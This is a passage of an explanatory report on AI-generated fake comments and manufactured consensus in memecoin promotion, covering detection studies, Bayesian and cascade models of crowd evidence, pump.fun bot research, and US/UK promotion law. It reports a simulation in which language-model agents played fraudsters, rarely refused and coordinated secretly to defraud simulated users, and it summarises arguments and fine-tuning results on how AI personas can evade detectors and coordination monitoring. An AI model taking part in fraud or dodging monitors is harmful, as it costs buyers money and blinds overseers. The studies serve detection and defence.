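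Newer cases also come to light selectively. ZachXBT noticed a network with AI-generated personas in 2026 because its accounts behaved alike, and generated replies for Kaito points became notorious because they annoyed so many people. The companies that run models can see the requests as well as the resulting posts, but their reports of misuse can cover only customers they have caught. An operator who runs an openly released model on their own computer leaves no record with the company that made it.

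### Text that reads like a tweet

Ordinary chatbot prose has recognizable features. Dawkins and colleagues compared 11,000 human tweets with generated posts on the same eleven subjects, including climate change and Brexit. GPT-4o's posts were longer and used far more emojis. Most of these differences shrank or disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on up to 2,000 ordinary tweets. Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model.

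The table shows how often detectors and people correctly judged whether a post was human-written or AI-generated. Half of the posts in the detectors' tests were human-written, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Who or what judged the posts | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A detector trained on the same model's posts | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, with no special training | 94.5% | 49.4% |
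| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The first row is unrealistically favourable to the detector, because an investigator rarely has posts known to come from the operator's private model. Training the detector on posts from a closely related model didn't fully make up for not having them. Across all the fine-tuned models, the best ready-made detector reached only 61%. The 250 human participants did barely better than chance, so even a reader's confident feeling that a comment "sounds like AI" is weak evidence.

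These results concern single English posts about political controversies, not tokens. Dawkins and colleagues recommend combining text with evidence about accounts and networks, as the fox8 investigation did. They also point out that using a model to write isn't wrong in itself. A real token owner with poor English may use one to express an honest opinion, and a perfect detector of AI-written text would flag that owner's post but miss one written by a paid human shill.

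### Groups of AI agents in a simulated fraud

A comment bot only posts text, but an agent, a language model that chooses its own actions towards a goal, can also follow up with people who reply. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether groups of agents could use these abilities to commit fraud.

Researchers built a simulated social network with 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters, all played by language models. Each ordinary user had an age, a gender and a personality. The fraudsters had instructions to get as many users as possible to send money. They started with a stock of fraudulent posts covering 28 kinds of scam, including investment fraud, and could post, comment, like, send private messages and plan together in secret.

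The researchers kept the same model, Qwen-2.5-32B, in the role of the ordinary users and changed the model playing the fraudsters.

| Model playing the fraudsters | Users defrauded | Private chats that ended in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning | 17% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 45.8% |
| o4-mini | 6% | 44.4% |
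| GPT-4o | 4% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% | 0% |

More capable models generally did more damage, but the damage didn't depend only on private persuasion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won over a slightly larger share of its private contacts than DeepSeek-R1, yet defrauded fewer than half as many users. DeepSeek-R1's agents were much more active in public, writing 1,548 comments compared with 193 by GPT-4o's agents. About 15% of posts by DeepSeek-R1's agents drew a comment from at least one accomplice. When the researchers stopped these agents from planning together in private, the share of users defrauded fell from 41% to 17%.

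The models rarely refused to take part. Llama 3.1 405B often took no action, but among the others, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at only 0.3%.

The main weakness of the experiment is that its victims are simulated users, who have no savings to lose or friends to ask. When the researchers replaced Qwen-2.5-32B with DeepSeek-V3 as the ordinary users, and used DeepSeek-V3 for the fraudsters as well, the share defrauded fell from 11% to 1%. If the result depends that much on the choice of model, we can't use the percentages to estimate how many people would fall for the same messages.

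The proportion of fraudsters also matters. With ten fraudsters among 500 ordinary users, DeepSeek-V3 defrauded only 1.4% of them. With 100 users, the share it defrauded varied between 11% and 15% in runs that seem to have used the same settings, so a gap of a few points between two models may be chance. The comparison with and without secret planning is more informative, because the gap is large and the simulated victims were the same.

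In the simulation, a monitoring model that read public activity and banned suspicious accounts cut the share of users defrauded by DeepSeek-V3 from 15% to 3%. It caught about three-quarters of the fraudsters and banned no ordinary users. Warning labels were less effective. They reduced the number of victims, but a slightly larger share of DeepSeek-V3's private chats ended in fraud.

### Can varied personas hide a campaign?

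The fox8 accounts were exposed because they behaved alike. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that better-run networks won't be exposed this way. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions and need little supervision.

Investigators usually find coordination by looking for accounts whose behaviour is so similar that they are unlikely to be acting independently, such as 50 accounts that post the same sentence in the same minute. A language model can give each account its own vocabulary, interests and posting hours. It can also have one account express doubts and another answer them. If the accounts differ as much as real people do, a test for unusual similarity is much less likely to detect the coordination.

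Some field evidence suggests a move in this direction. For the NATO centre's report, Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, compared older networks with ones from 2024 and 2025. The older bots mostly followed and promoted one another, as fox8's did. The newer ones interacted less with each other and commented more under posts by influencers and journalists, where they could reach a real audience. But the comparison used Cyabra's own detection system, so the only sophisticated accounts it includes are those the company could still detect.

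A political operator can spread a message over months, but a token promoter usually needs buyers to arrive within hours. The promoter's personas, however different, must therefore all steer people towards the same token at about the same time. If their wallets also buy it, the blockchain may show that the money came from a common source. Real fans can leave similar traces, but the timing and wallet records at least give investigators evidence that doesn't depend on writing style.

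Schroeder and colleagues say the possible harms depend on how platforms respond, and they acknowledge that large campaigns can achieve little. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions. The operation shows that a campaign can produce a lot of text without reaching many people, but it relied on human workers, so it doesn't show what an AI swarm could do.

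Simulations haven't closed that gap. Olejnik and colleagues simulated influence campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and compared the audience's beliefs with those in a matching run without the campaign. They built the system to trace each step, from a post to the simulated users who saw it, and say it doesn't estimate real-world persuasion.

### Do token promoters need better prose?

The comments on many token pages are crude. Luo and colleagues identify pump.fun comment bots by their contextless, slogan-like hype, such as "Bro moon incoming right now". ("Moon" is crypto slang for a sharp price rise.) A program could pick lines like this at random from a short list. Such lines remain common, which suggests that promoters may not easily gain more by writing better ones.

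This evidence has its own selection problem. If researchers recognise comment bots by their slogans, they will miss a bot that asks a sensible question about the token's supply. The slogans show that crude bots exist and that somebody thinks they are worth running, but not that all comment bots are crude.

Human writing on the same site can be formulaic too. Long and Huang scored token descriptions for stock openings, stock promotional phrases and repetitive vocabulary. Even in the group of creators whose behaviour looked most organic, a quarter of the typical creator's token descriptions had at least some of these features. A polished, original comment might stand out more on such a page than another slogan would.

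Some of the audience doesn't read the comments. A trading program that uses the number of replies as a buying signal counts a slogan and a thoughtful paragraph equally, and a person glancing at the reply count may do the same. To influence these buyers, a promoter needs more comments or more accounts, and a language model's fluency doesn't help.

A language model's fluency is more useful in conversation than in one-way posts. A newcomer in a Telegram group may ask who the developers are or why one wallet holds so much, and a slogan won't satisfy them. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, 10.8% of DeepSeek-R1's private chats ended in fraud when the limit was five rounds of conversation, and 60.2% when it was 40. The victims were also language models, so these rates may not apply to people. Patient conversation is also the work that costs a promoter most when people are paid to do it.

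## Why an apparent crowd persuades, and what fake comments do to buyers

Manufactured consensus is a false appearance that many people have independently reached the same favourable opinion. Promoters can create it by inflating the number of supporters, as Ian Macalinao did with his eleven invented developers, or by hiding why real people agree, as influencers do when they conceal a payment. Sensible buyers can fall for it, because someone who can't investigate a token's creator has good reason to consider others' opinions of it, provided those people made up their own minds.

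### What five endorsements are worth

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman explained why independence matters. Another person's agreement is evidence for a claim only if that person would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. A disciple who repeats whatever a guru says will agree either way, so a thousand such disciples add no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

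Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. Suppose a buyer gives a new token a 10% chance of having lasting support, which is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an honest person who looks at the token will endorse it 40% of the time if it has lasting support, and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the token has lasting support ÷ chance of the evidence if it doesn't).

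One honest endorsement doubles the odds, so five independent ones multiply them by 32. Starting odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, become 32 to 9, or 78%. The same five comments are much weaker evidence if they don't come from honest, independent people.

| Who is behind the five comments | Odds multiplied by | Belief in lasting support afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Five people who each judged independently | 32 | 78% |
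| One independent person, and four who copy that person half the time | 3.7 | 29% |
| One sincere person with five accounts | 2 | 18% |
| Five people who would post praise regardless | 1 | 10% |

Goldman allowed for partial independence. People who copy half the time still add some evidence, because they judge for themselves the rest of the time. But in this example, four of them together add slightly less than one fully independent person does.

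A buyer usually can't tell which row of the table applies, and even a small suspicion of promotion greatly lowers the buyer's belief. Suppose one token in 100 has a promoter who always posts five admiring comments, whatever the token's merits. The buyer's belief after seeing five comments then falls from 78% to about 18%. Five honest people would all endorse even a well-supported token only about 1% of the time, so a promoter is about as likely an explanation as real enthusiasm. If honest people endorsed tokens more readily, at rates of 80% and 40%, the belief would fall only to 65%.

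Fake comments therefore also hurt honest projects, because a careful buyer has to discount praise that real supporters wrote.

### How two early buyers can start a cascade

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 how a crowd of honest people can form based on very little information. In their model of an "information cascade", people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private hint that is right, say, 60% of the time. They can see earlier people's choices but not their hints.

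The first person follows their own hint. Suppose they adopt, and the second person does too. If the third person's hint is unfavourable, it cancels out the first person's favourable one, and the second person's choice tips the balance towards adopting. (The second person's choice is weaker evidence than the first's because, with an unfavourable hint, they would have tossed a coin.) So the third person adopts regardless of their own hint, as does everyone after them. These later adoptions make the crowd larger without adding any information.

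When hints are 60% reliable, the crowd ends up making the wrong choice about 37% of the time, barely better than the 40% error rate of a person who ignores everyone else.

A promoter can start this process deliberately by posing as the first two adopters. Everyone who follows may be real and sincere, so an investigator who counts the fake adopters will find only two and may conclude that they hardly mattered.

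The model keeps the price fixed, but on a token's bonding curve each purchase raises the price of the next, so later buyers need more confidence to follow. Buyers also have reason to ignore the first two wallets if they suspect that these belong to the creator. Cascades rest on so little information that one credible piece of news, such as a large sale by the creator, can reverse them.

### Buying without believing

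Some buyers don't believe the hype but expect other people to follow it. Suppose someone puts $100 into a token whose price will soon either double or halve. If the chance of doubling is 30%, the average outcome is $95, so buying is a bad bet. If a wave of comments raises that chance to 40%, the average outcome is $110, which is still a gain after fees. The buyer now has a reason to buy, even though their opinion of the token is the same.

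Fake comments can deceive a buyer who is counting on other people to push up the price, because they make more people seem interested than really are. If most of the apparent crowd is the promoter's own accounts, few real buyers will arrive to raise the price.

Staged profits can attract the same kind of buyer. BTC-ECHO's *Memecoin-Millionäre auf Pump.fun* reports that Bitquery examined 3,170 gains of at least $100,000 each on pump.fun and PumpSwap between October 2025 and August 2026. They totalled $752.5 million, but Bitquery could trace only 26% to regular trading. One trader appeared to turn $4,223 into $4.92 million in 57 minutes, but a single wallet had bought 99% of the tokens the trader sold, and the trader had sent that wallet $1.4 million in SOL over the previous two days.

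Public wallet rankings display gains like these, and people may copy the supposed winner's next purchase. But the other 74% is not necessarily fake. In 51% of the total, wallets sold tokens they had received from other addresses, and people also move tokens between their own wallets for ordinary reasons.

Trading records don't show why people bought a token. Pump.fun flags purchases made at the instant a token is created as possible bot activity, yet Ding and colleagues found that tokens with such purchases had over a third more traders. They suggest that many of these traders were naive and fell into a trap despite the warning. But someone who expected others to buy might also ignore the warning, or even take it as a sign that a campaign had begun. If so, labelling comments as fake would encourage some people to buy, even though it would protect others.

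### How researchers classified the comments

Ding and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on fake comments. They sampled 6,000 pump.fun tokens, split equally among those that sold less than 20% of their supply on the curve, those that sold more but didn't graduate, and those that graduated. When they compared whole tokens, they weighted these groups to match their true shares.

They then had a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, label comments as written by a bot or a human. They gave it 16 labelled examples. The bot comments came from a YouTube advertisement for a comment bot, and the researchers picked out and labelled the human comments themselves. The instructions described bot comments as short slogans without context that expressed hype or hostility, and human comments as more personal and reasoned. A reply to another user counted as a sign of a human.

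The researchers counted a token as having a comment bot if the model labelled at least one of its comments as bot-written. By this measure, 26% of tokens had one.

That figure could be too high, because real fans also write slogans. Only one of the model's six examples of human comments was positive about the token, and it was a reply to another user. Without an example of a human posting a standalone positive comment, the model may have learned to treat ordinary enthusiasm as a sign of a bot.

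Hostile comments could also count. The bot examples included "Run" and "Dev is selling" ("dev" means the token's creator). A rival's bot might post such a warning to damage the token, but a real person might post it because the creator is selling.

If one comment labeled as bot-written is enough to count a token as having bots, tokens with more comments are more likely to be counted by mistake. Ding and colleagues don't report an error rate, but suppose the model wrongly labels 3% of human comments as bot-written. A token with ten human comments and no bots would then have a 26% chance of at least one false label, and a token with 50 would have a 78% chance. Popular tokens attract more comments, so these errors would make comment bots seem to be associated with popularity even if the bots had no effect.

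The model looks for slogans, so it could also miss better-written bots. The sample size is unclear too. Ding and colleagues write that they collected comments for 1,000 tokens, but their summary statistics give a comment-bot label for all 6,000, and they don't explain the difference.

If 26% is roughly right, a few admiring comments are very weak evidence. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example thinks there is a 26% chance that a promoter would have posted all five comments regardless. The buyer's belief in lasting support should then rise only from 10% to about 10.3%.

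### What happened after the first flagged comment

Tokens with a flagged comment had about 70% more traders than other tokens and a peak price about 28% higher, after allowing for other kinds of bots. But the comments may not be the cause, since popular tokens could attract more bots.

To get closer to cause and effect, Ding and colleagues tracked each token minute by minute and compared the number of traders in the half-hour before its first flagged comment with the number in the half-hour after. They then compared that change with the change at the same age in tokens that never had a flagged comment, a method called difference-in-differences.

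Suppose the flagged tokens go from 10 traders to 30, while unflagged tokens of the same age go from 10 to 14. If the flagged tokens had grown like the others, they would have 14 traders, so 30 is about 114% more than expected. The study's actual estimate was 116%.

The researchers used a "stacked" version of the method. They made a separate comparison for each minute of a token's life at which a first flagged comment appeared, then pooled the comparisons into about 6.3 million observations. This avoids a known problem with simpler versions, which can use tokens that already have comment bots as the comparison group for tokens that get them later.

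Wash trading had a similar estimated effect. The table sets the two results side by side, with average profits and losses per token.

| | Comment bot | Wash trading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 26% | 4% |
| Extra traders after it first appears | 116% | 98% |
| Creator's profit, without and with it | $131.87, $137.61 | $124.32, $556.08 |
| Loss per other trader, without and with it | $5.89, $5.87 | $6.37, $4.47 |

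Creators earned $5.74 more, or about 4%, on tokens with flagged comments, before subtracting the cost of any bot. Other traders each lost two cents less on these tokens, so the average buyer was no worse off, though still likely to lose money. If the comments attract more buyers, more people lose money.

The creator's profit was only 4% higher, which is hard to reconcile with the 116% increase in traders. If each trader loses about the same amount, more than doubling their number should more than double their combined losses, and that money has to go to the creator or to fees. However, the 116% covers only the half-hour after the first flagged comment, while the profits cover the token's life up to 12 hours after graduation. Many of the extra traders may have arrived earlier than they otherwise would have.

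Experience helped some traders avoid tokens with flagged comments. Ding and colleagues studied the histories of 2,448 traders, of whom 182 consistently made money and 830 consistently lost it. On average, 45% of the tokens that winners traded had a flagged comment, compared with 58% for losers. Losers got better at avoiding such tokens at first, but then stopped improving. The winners may have recognised fake comments, but they also preferred smaller, earlier-stage tokens, which probably have fewer comments of any kind.

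### Did the comments bring the traders?

Ding and colleagues conclude that comment bots have a strong causal effect on the number of traders. Their method controls for permanent differences between tokens and for changes that all tokens go through as they age, but not for a sudden burst of interest in one token.

Suppose a celebrity mentions a token 12 minutes after launch. Buyers rush in, and a minute later one of them writes "to the moon". If the language model mistakenly labels that comment as bot-written, the token will have many more traders after its first flagged comment than before, while the comparison tokens will have no such jump. The method will then attribute the increase to the comment, even though the celebrity brought the buyers. The same error can occur with real bots if promoters switch them on when they see interest starting to rise.

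Promoters may also run several kinds of bot together. Ding and colleagues describe a service that sells fake comments, wash trading and concealed purchases through a single menu. They tested comments and wash trading separately, so if a promoter started both at the same time, they could have counted the same new traders in both tests.

The similarity between the two results is another reason for doubt. A trade moves a token to pump.fun's front page, but a comment is visible only to people who have already opened the token's page. Ding and colleagues use this difference to explain why comment bots add so little to creators' profits. But it should also lead us to expect comments to bring in far fewer traders than wash trading, yet the estimate for comments is slightly higher.

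It is also unclear how well the estimate represents ordinary tokens. The researchers say they weighted their comparisons of whole tokens, but don't mention doing so for the minute-by-minute test. Without weights, graduated tokens would influence the result far more than their tiny share of real launches justifies.

Bots the language model missed would lower the estimate, because some comparison tokens would have had fake comments too. The other problems mostly raise it, so 116% is probably too high. Fake comments may well attract some buyers, but the study can't separate them from those who would have bought anyway.

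Pump.fun could run a much better test by hiding suspected bot comments on a random half of new tokens and comparing how many people buy tokens in each half. Researchers could instead post fake comments on random tokens, but this would deceive buyers, who might lose money.

### How selection can imitate an effect

In the July preprint *Coordinated Sniper Cohorts on Pump.fun*, Kamat (2026) asked whether groups of wallets that repeatedly buy early together attract other buyers. Kamat left the groups' own purchases out of the count, since otherwise a group of ten wallets would seem to attract ten buyers just by buying. Kamat also matched tokens on ten launch features, in case the groups had picked tokens that would have done well anyway.

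Kamat also ran a placebo test, applying the same analysis to equally active wallets that didn't belong to a group. If those wallets also seem to attract buyers, something other than coordination must explain at least part of the apparent effect. Kamat withdrew all the study's numerical results in October 2026 because some sales had been recorded as purchases and many real purchases were missing. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how many buyers the groups attracted, but its checks are still the right ones to make.

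An invented example shows how misleading selection can be. Of 100 new tokens, 20 are popular and will get 50 buyers each, while 80 are dull and will get five each. A group of skilled traders buys 15 of the popular tokens and five of the dull ones. Their tokens average about 39 buyers and the rest about eight, so the group seems to have multiplied the number of buyers by five, even though it attracted none of them.

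Gafarov found that tokens bought by known groups of early buyers tended to rise quickly and then fall, but so did comparable tokens without those groups.

Gafarov also studied larger teams of fast wallets. Tokens they bought were two to four times as likely to reach 20 SOL on the curve, but no more likely to graduate. Once Gafarov accounted for how a token was already trading, knowing that a team had bought it didn't improve predictions. The teams may have briefly pushed up some tokens, or they may have been good at spotting tokens that were already rising.

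Researchers could run a similar check on comments by comparing each flagged token with an unflagged one that had the same number of traders and the same price movement in the minutes just before the comment. If the difference disappeared, the comments were probably appearing on tokens that had already attracted traders.

### Artificial growth among the biggest winners

Promoters can also fake a crowd through trades. In *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, Mongardini and Mei (2025) collected 34,988 memecoins in October 2024, mostly from four blockchains including Solana. They followed prices for three months, and 707 tokens more than doubled. Of these, 82.6% showed signs of artificial growth. The figure in the study's final version is 82.89%.

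These percentages don't measure fake comments. The researchers looked mainly for wash trading and for what they call liquidity pool-based price inflation, in which a small purchase causes a large price rise. This works when the pool holds little money. If a pool holds $1,000 worth of SOL and uses the constant-product rule, a purchase of about $414 doubles the token's price.

The 82.89% figure also applies only to the most successful 2% of tokens, which the researchers chose for their price rises. Manipulation that itself raises prices will naturally be common in such a group. The figure gives buyers good reason to distrust a memecoin that has suddenly doubled, but it doesn't mean that four-fifths of all memecoins are manipulated.

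The harm to buyers is clearer. Mongardini and Mei identified more than 17,000 addresses that had lost a total of over $9.3 million to these schemes, or very roughly $550 each. In the first version of their paper, 62.9% of the fast-rising tokens that ended in a pump-and-dump or rug pull had earlier signs of artificial growth. Among tokens that price-tracking sites had removed, the share was 86.67%. This fits a pattern in which promoters make a token look popular and then sell to the people it attracts.

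*Meme Coin Factories* (2026), another large study of pump.fun, treats social media manipulation as a separate strategy, which Gafarov's summary lists alongside wash trading, hiding the creator's wallets, coordinated selling and copycat coins. The study also found a market for manipulation tools, so a creator can buy a fake crowd without technical skill.

Some token creators hide behind extra wallets at launch. Ding and colleagues found such wallets in 24% of tokens. Bitquery found signs of them in 21% of 8.2 million launches between October 2025 and October 2026, according to *打擊迷因幣搶先交易 Pump.fun祭出創世區塊手續費* (方, 2026).

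Estimates for snipers differ much more. Bitquery reported signs of them in 28% of launches, and Ding and colleagues reported them in 84%, probably because the two used different definitions. Snipers are real buyers, but many buy almost anything new, so their purchases are weak evidence of a token's quality.

Pump.fun announced that from 4 December 2026 it would charge an extra fee on all trades in a token's first block except those from the creator's main wallet. Its co-founder Alon Cohen said the fee might not end the practice but would make it more expensive.

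### Bot posts and long-run returns

*Social Media Engagement and Cryptocurrency Performance* (Qureshi and Zaman, 2022), a study from MIT and Yale, examined 48 coins that launched between 2019 and 2021. Each coin had set out to raise at least $1 million, so these were much larger projects than a typical pump.fun token. The researchers collected 1.36 million tweets about the coins from each one's first month, then followed its price for up to a year.

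They measured how strongly people reacted to posts about each coin. In its simplest form, with only one kind of reaction, the measure is

engagement = reactions received ÷ (tweets × followers, added up over all the accounts).

If an account with 1,000 followers posts ten tweets about a coin and gets 50 likes in total, the engagement is 50 ÷ (1,000 × 10), or 0.5%. Most coins in the study had engagement between 0.001% and 0.1%.

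Coins with very low engagement had poor returns, probably because few people were interested in them. Coins with very high engagement also had poor returns, which the researchers attribute to bots that like and repost everything about a coin. They also measured bot posts separately and found that coins with more of them generally had lower returns, although engagement predicted returns better.

Krypto, a coin used in an online game, had the highest engagement. Blockworks' *Crypto returns are worse if Twitter bots drive engagement* reports that it was up 49% after two months but later fell below its starting price. We would expect this pattern if bots had created a false impression of demand, but many coins without bots also rose and then collapsed.

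Only krypto and one other coin scored above 0.1%, so there is little evidence about the effects of very high engagement. Most of the 48 coins launched in 2021, which makes it hard to separate the effect of bots from that year's boom and the crash that followed. Weak projects may also be more likely to buy bots, in which case bots would be a warning sign for investors without causing the losses.

These long-run results are compatible with those of Ding and colleagues, because fake attention could bring in traders within minutes and still leave a coin with no lasting support. Anyone who bought because of the attention would then hold a token that fewer people wanted.

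### Why covert persuasion did so little in politics

A field experiment on political views suggests that hidden persuasion can be weak. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

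Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers argue that laboratory studies exaggerate the political danger of AI, because in everyday life a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a UK study of nearly 20,000 conversations in which AI models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable persuasion in the real world. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also warns that persuasive ability may not lead to much real influence.

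Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Fake comments are closer to manipulation. "This is going to the moon" gives no reason to buy and works mainly by making it seem that one more person believes in the token. The political experiment used a single chatbot, so it didn't test the effect of an apparent crowd.

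Covert influence could also be more effective at selling a token than at changing a political opinion. The chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up, while someone reading a token's comments is already thinking about that token and can buy it within seconds. Many people have held their political views for years and have friends who share them, but no one has had time to form a settled opinion about a token that appeared two minutes ago. A political campaign also needs people to keep their new opinion until election day, while a promoter needs buyers to stay convinced only until they buy.

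Fake comments may have less effect on token buyers, because many traders know that comment bots are common and may ignore them. Buying a token also risks money, unlike changing a political opinion.

But a promoter can profit from an effect that would hardly matter in politics. Suppose 10,000 people see a new token's page and fake comments persuade 1% of them to buy. (The 1% is an illustration, since the political result doesn't carry over to tokens.) If those 100 people spend 0.1 SOL each, they put 10 SOL into the bonding curve. That raises the price of a token nobody else has bought by 78%, and a creator who bought first can sell to them at a profit.

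## What the law and platform rules forbid

Most of the laws that apply to coordinated crypto hype were written with stock promoters and dishonest advertisers in mind. Whether a post is illegal therefore depends on what the poster hides, and often on how the law classifies the token.

Several US agencies enforce the relevant laws. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices investments such as shares, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) fraud in commodities, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) deceptive advertising. The Department of Justice prosecutes crimes.

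### Fraud by false statement

Wire fraud is the broadest of the American offences and covers any kind of token. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant used a materially false statement in a scheme to get other people's money or property, meant to defraud, and used an interstate or international electronic communication, such as an internet post. A statement is material if it could influence a reasonable person's decision. The maximum sentence is usually 20 years.

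In 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* that tricking someone into a deal can be wire fraud even if the defendant didn't intend them to lose money overall. A promoter who argues that buyers received exactly the tokens they paid for therefore has a weaker defence than before.

A post that says "I just bought 5 SOL of this" is a false statement of fact if the buyer doesn't exist. A prediction such as "This is going to the moon" is much harder to prosecute by itself. Silence about a payment is harder still, because an influencer who praises a token without mentioning the payment hasn't lied unless they add something like "nobody pays me to say this".

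If the token is a security, the legal term for shares, bonds and similar investments, section 17(a) of the Securities Act also applies. It forbids schemes to defraud, obtaining money through untrue or misleadingly incomplete statements, and any practice that works as a fraud on the buyer. The SEC must prove intent or recklessness for the first, but only negligence for the other two.

The UK's Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to dishonestly make a false representation in order to gain money or cause someone a loss. A misleading statement counts if the speaker knows it might mislead. The maximum sentence is ten years.

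### Paid promotion without disclosure

Section 17(b) of the Securities Act forbids publicising a security in return for something of value from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer without fully disclosing the payment and its amount. This applies even when the promotion is entirely true. An underwriter helps an issuer sell a security, and a dealer trades securities as a business.

The duty to disclose applies even if the payment is indirect or will only arrive later. The payment needn't be cash, so discounted tokens from a KOL round can count if the influencer received them in return for promotion. But section 17(b) only covers payments from an issuer, underwriter or dealer, so it may not apply if an early buyer with no connection to the issuer pays an influencer to attract more buyers.

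In the best-known crypto case, Kim Kardashian posted on Instagram about EMAX, a token sold by EthereumMax. The SEC (2022) found that she had received $250,000 for the post and hadn't disclosed it. Without admitting or denying the findings, she agreed to pay $1.26 million, which covered a $1 million penalty and the fee with interest, and not to promote any crypto securities for three years.

Kardashian disclosed that her post was an advertisement by tagging it "#ad", but section 17(b) also required her to say how much she had received.

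In April 2017 the SEC announced actions against 27 people and companies over articles that praised stocks on investment websites. Promoters had secretly paid the writers, and more than 250 of the articles falsely stated that the companies they discussed had not paid for them. One writer published under his own name and at least nine pseudonyms, one of which he presented as a fund manager with almost 20 years' experience. Seventeen of the 27 settled, for amounts from about $2,200 to nearly $3 million.

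The fund manager was effectively a sock puppet. The SEC could bring the case without a law against pseudonyms because the writers had hidden payments and lied about them. However, the case depended on the articles being about securities, and most memecoins aren't securities.

### Why most memecoins fall outside securities law

A token that isn't a share or a bond can still be sold as part of an "investment contract", which is a security. The usual test comes from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*, a 1946 Supreme Court case. Under that test, an arrangement is an investment contract if people put money into a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from someone else's efforts.

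In February 2025 the SEC's *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* concluded that typical memecoins fail this test because buyers aren't funding a business and the price depends on speculation and market sentiment. The staff said federal securities laws therefore don't protect people who buy or hold these tokens. The staff left fraud to other federal and state agencies.

According to one footnote, buyers probably can't reasonably expect profits from promoters' efforts if the promoters do little more than hype a coin on social media and get it listed on trading platforms. So a creator who offers only hype is less likely to come under securities law than one who also promises to build something.

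Under the SEC staff's view that ordinary memecoins are not securities, section 17(b) doesn't apply to paid posts about them, and the SEC can't use section 17(a) against a memecoin pump-and-dump. Buyers can't bring private claims under the securities laws either. In *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities*, Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues (2025) wrote that who will oversee memecoins is an open question. SEC Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw disagreed with the staff, arguing that people issue memecoins to make money, as they do any other financial product.

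In March 2026, the Commission replaced the staff statement, which had no legal force, with a formal interpretation that the CFTC joined (Federal Register, 2026). The interpretation keeps the main conclusion. It classes memecoins as "digital collectibles", which are not themselves securities, and gives the dog-themed token WIF as an example. It classes Dogecoin as a "digital commodity" because it runs on its own working network.

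The interpretation also explains how a memecoin's creator can end up selling an investment contract. A creator is probably offering one if they publish a timetable for building a game, name the team, explain the funding and tell buyers how the game will make them money. A paid influencer would then have to disclose the fee and its amount. A picture of a dog with an invitation to have fun, or vague talk of "big plans", wouldn't normally be enough.

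Under securities law, a promise from an unconnected fan doesn't count, because buyers can't reasonably rely on strangers to speak for the creator. But it does count if the creator authorised it or colluded with the person who made it, so a creator can't safely avoid the law by having supposed fans announce the timetable.

The SEC also considered airdrops, in which a project gives tokens away. It decided that a true gift of non-security tokens involves no investment of money and so isn't an investment contract. This decision doesn't cover tokens given in return for reposting an announcement or writing an article, so reward-for-posting schemes of the kind Kaito ran can't rely on it. That doesn't mean every such reward is a security.

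### Disclosure rules that don't depend on securities law

The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices whether or not the product is a security. The FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how this applies to influencers. An endorser must clearly disclose any connection with the seller that could affect how much people trust the endorsement, unless the audience would already expect it. A fee, free tokens or a discounted allocation could each count as such a connection.

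Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, an influencer who gets a token cheaply in a key opinion leader (KOL) round and then promotes it must tell followers about the deal, even if no written agreement required the promotion. Unlike section 17(b) of the Securities Act, the Guides don't require the influencer to disclose the exact amount received. A plain "ad" at the start of a written post can be enough.

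The penalties are weaker, however, because the FTC generally can't fine a first offender under the Act alone. It can seek an order to stop the conduct, then fine the offender for later violations of that order.

Britain relies less on disclosure and more on restricting who can promote investments. Under section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, nobody acting in the course of business may communicate an invitation or inducement to invest unless an authorised firm makes or approves it, or an exemption applies. Crypto firms registered with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) under anti-money-laundering rules can also make their own promotions. The government extended section 21 to most tradable tokens, including memecoins, in October 2023.

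Breaching the UK's financial promotion rules can bring up to two years in prison. Promoters abroad can also break the law if their posts can have an effect in the UK. The FCA has warned that even a meme can be a financial promotion.

An influencer who writes "paid advertisement, I received £5,000" would satisfy the FTC's Guides but still break section 21 if no authorised firm had approved the post. An approved promotion must also carry risk warnings, and first-time customers of a crypto firm must wait at least 24 hours before investing. The price of a newly launched memecoin has usually collapsed before that wait ends.

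### Fake endorsements

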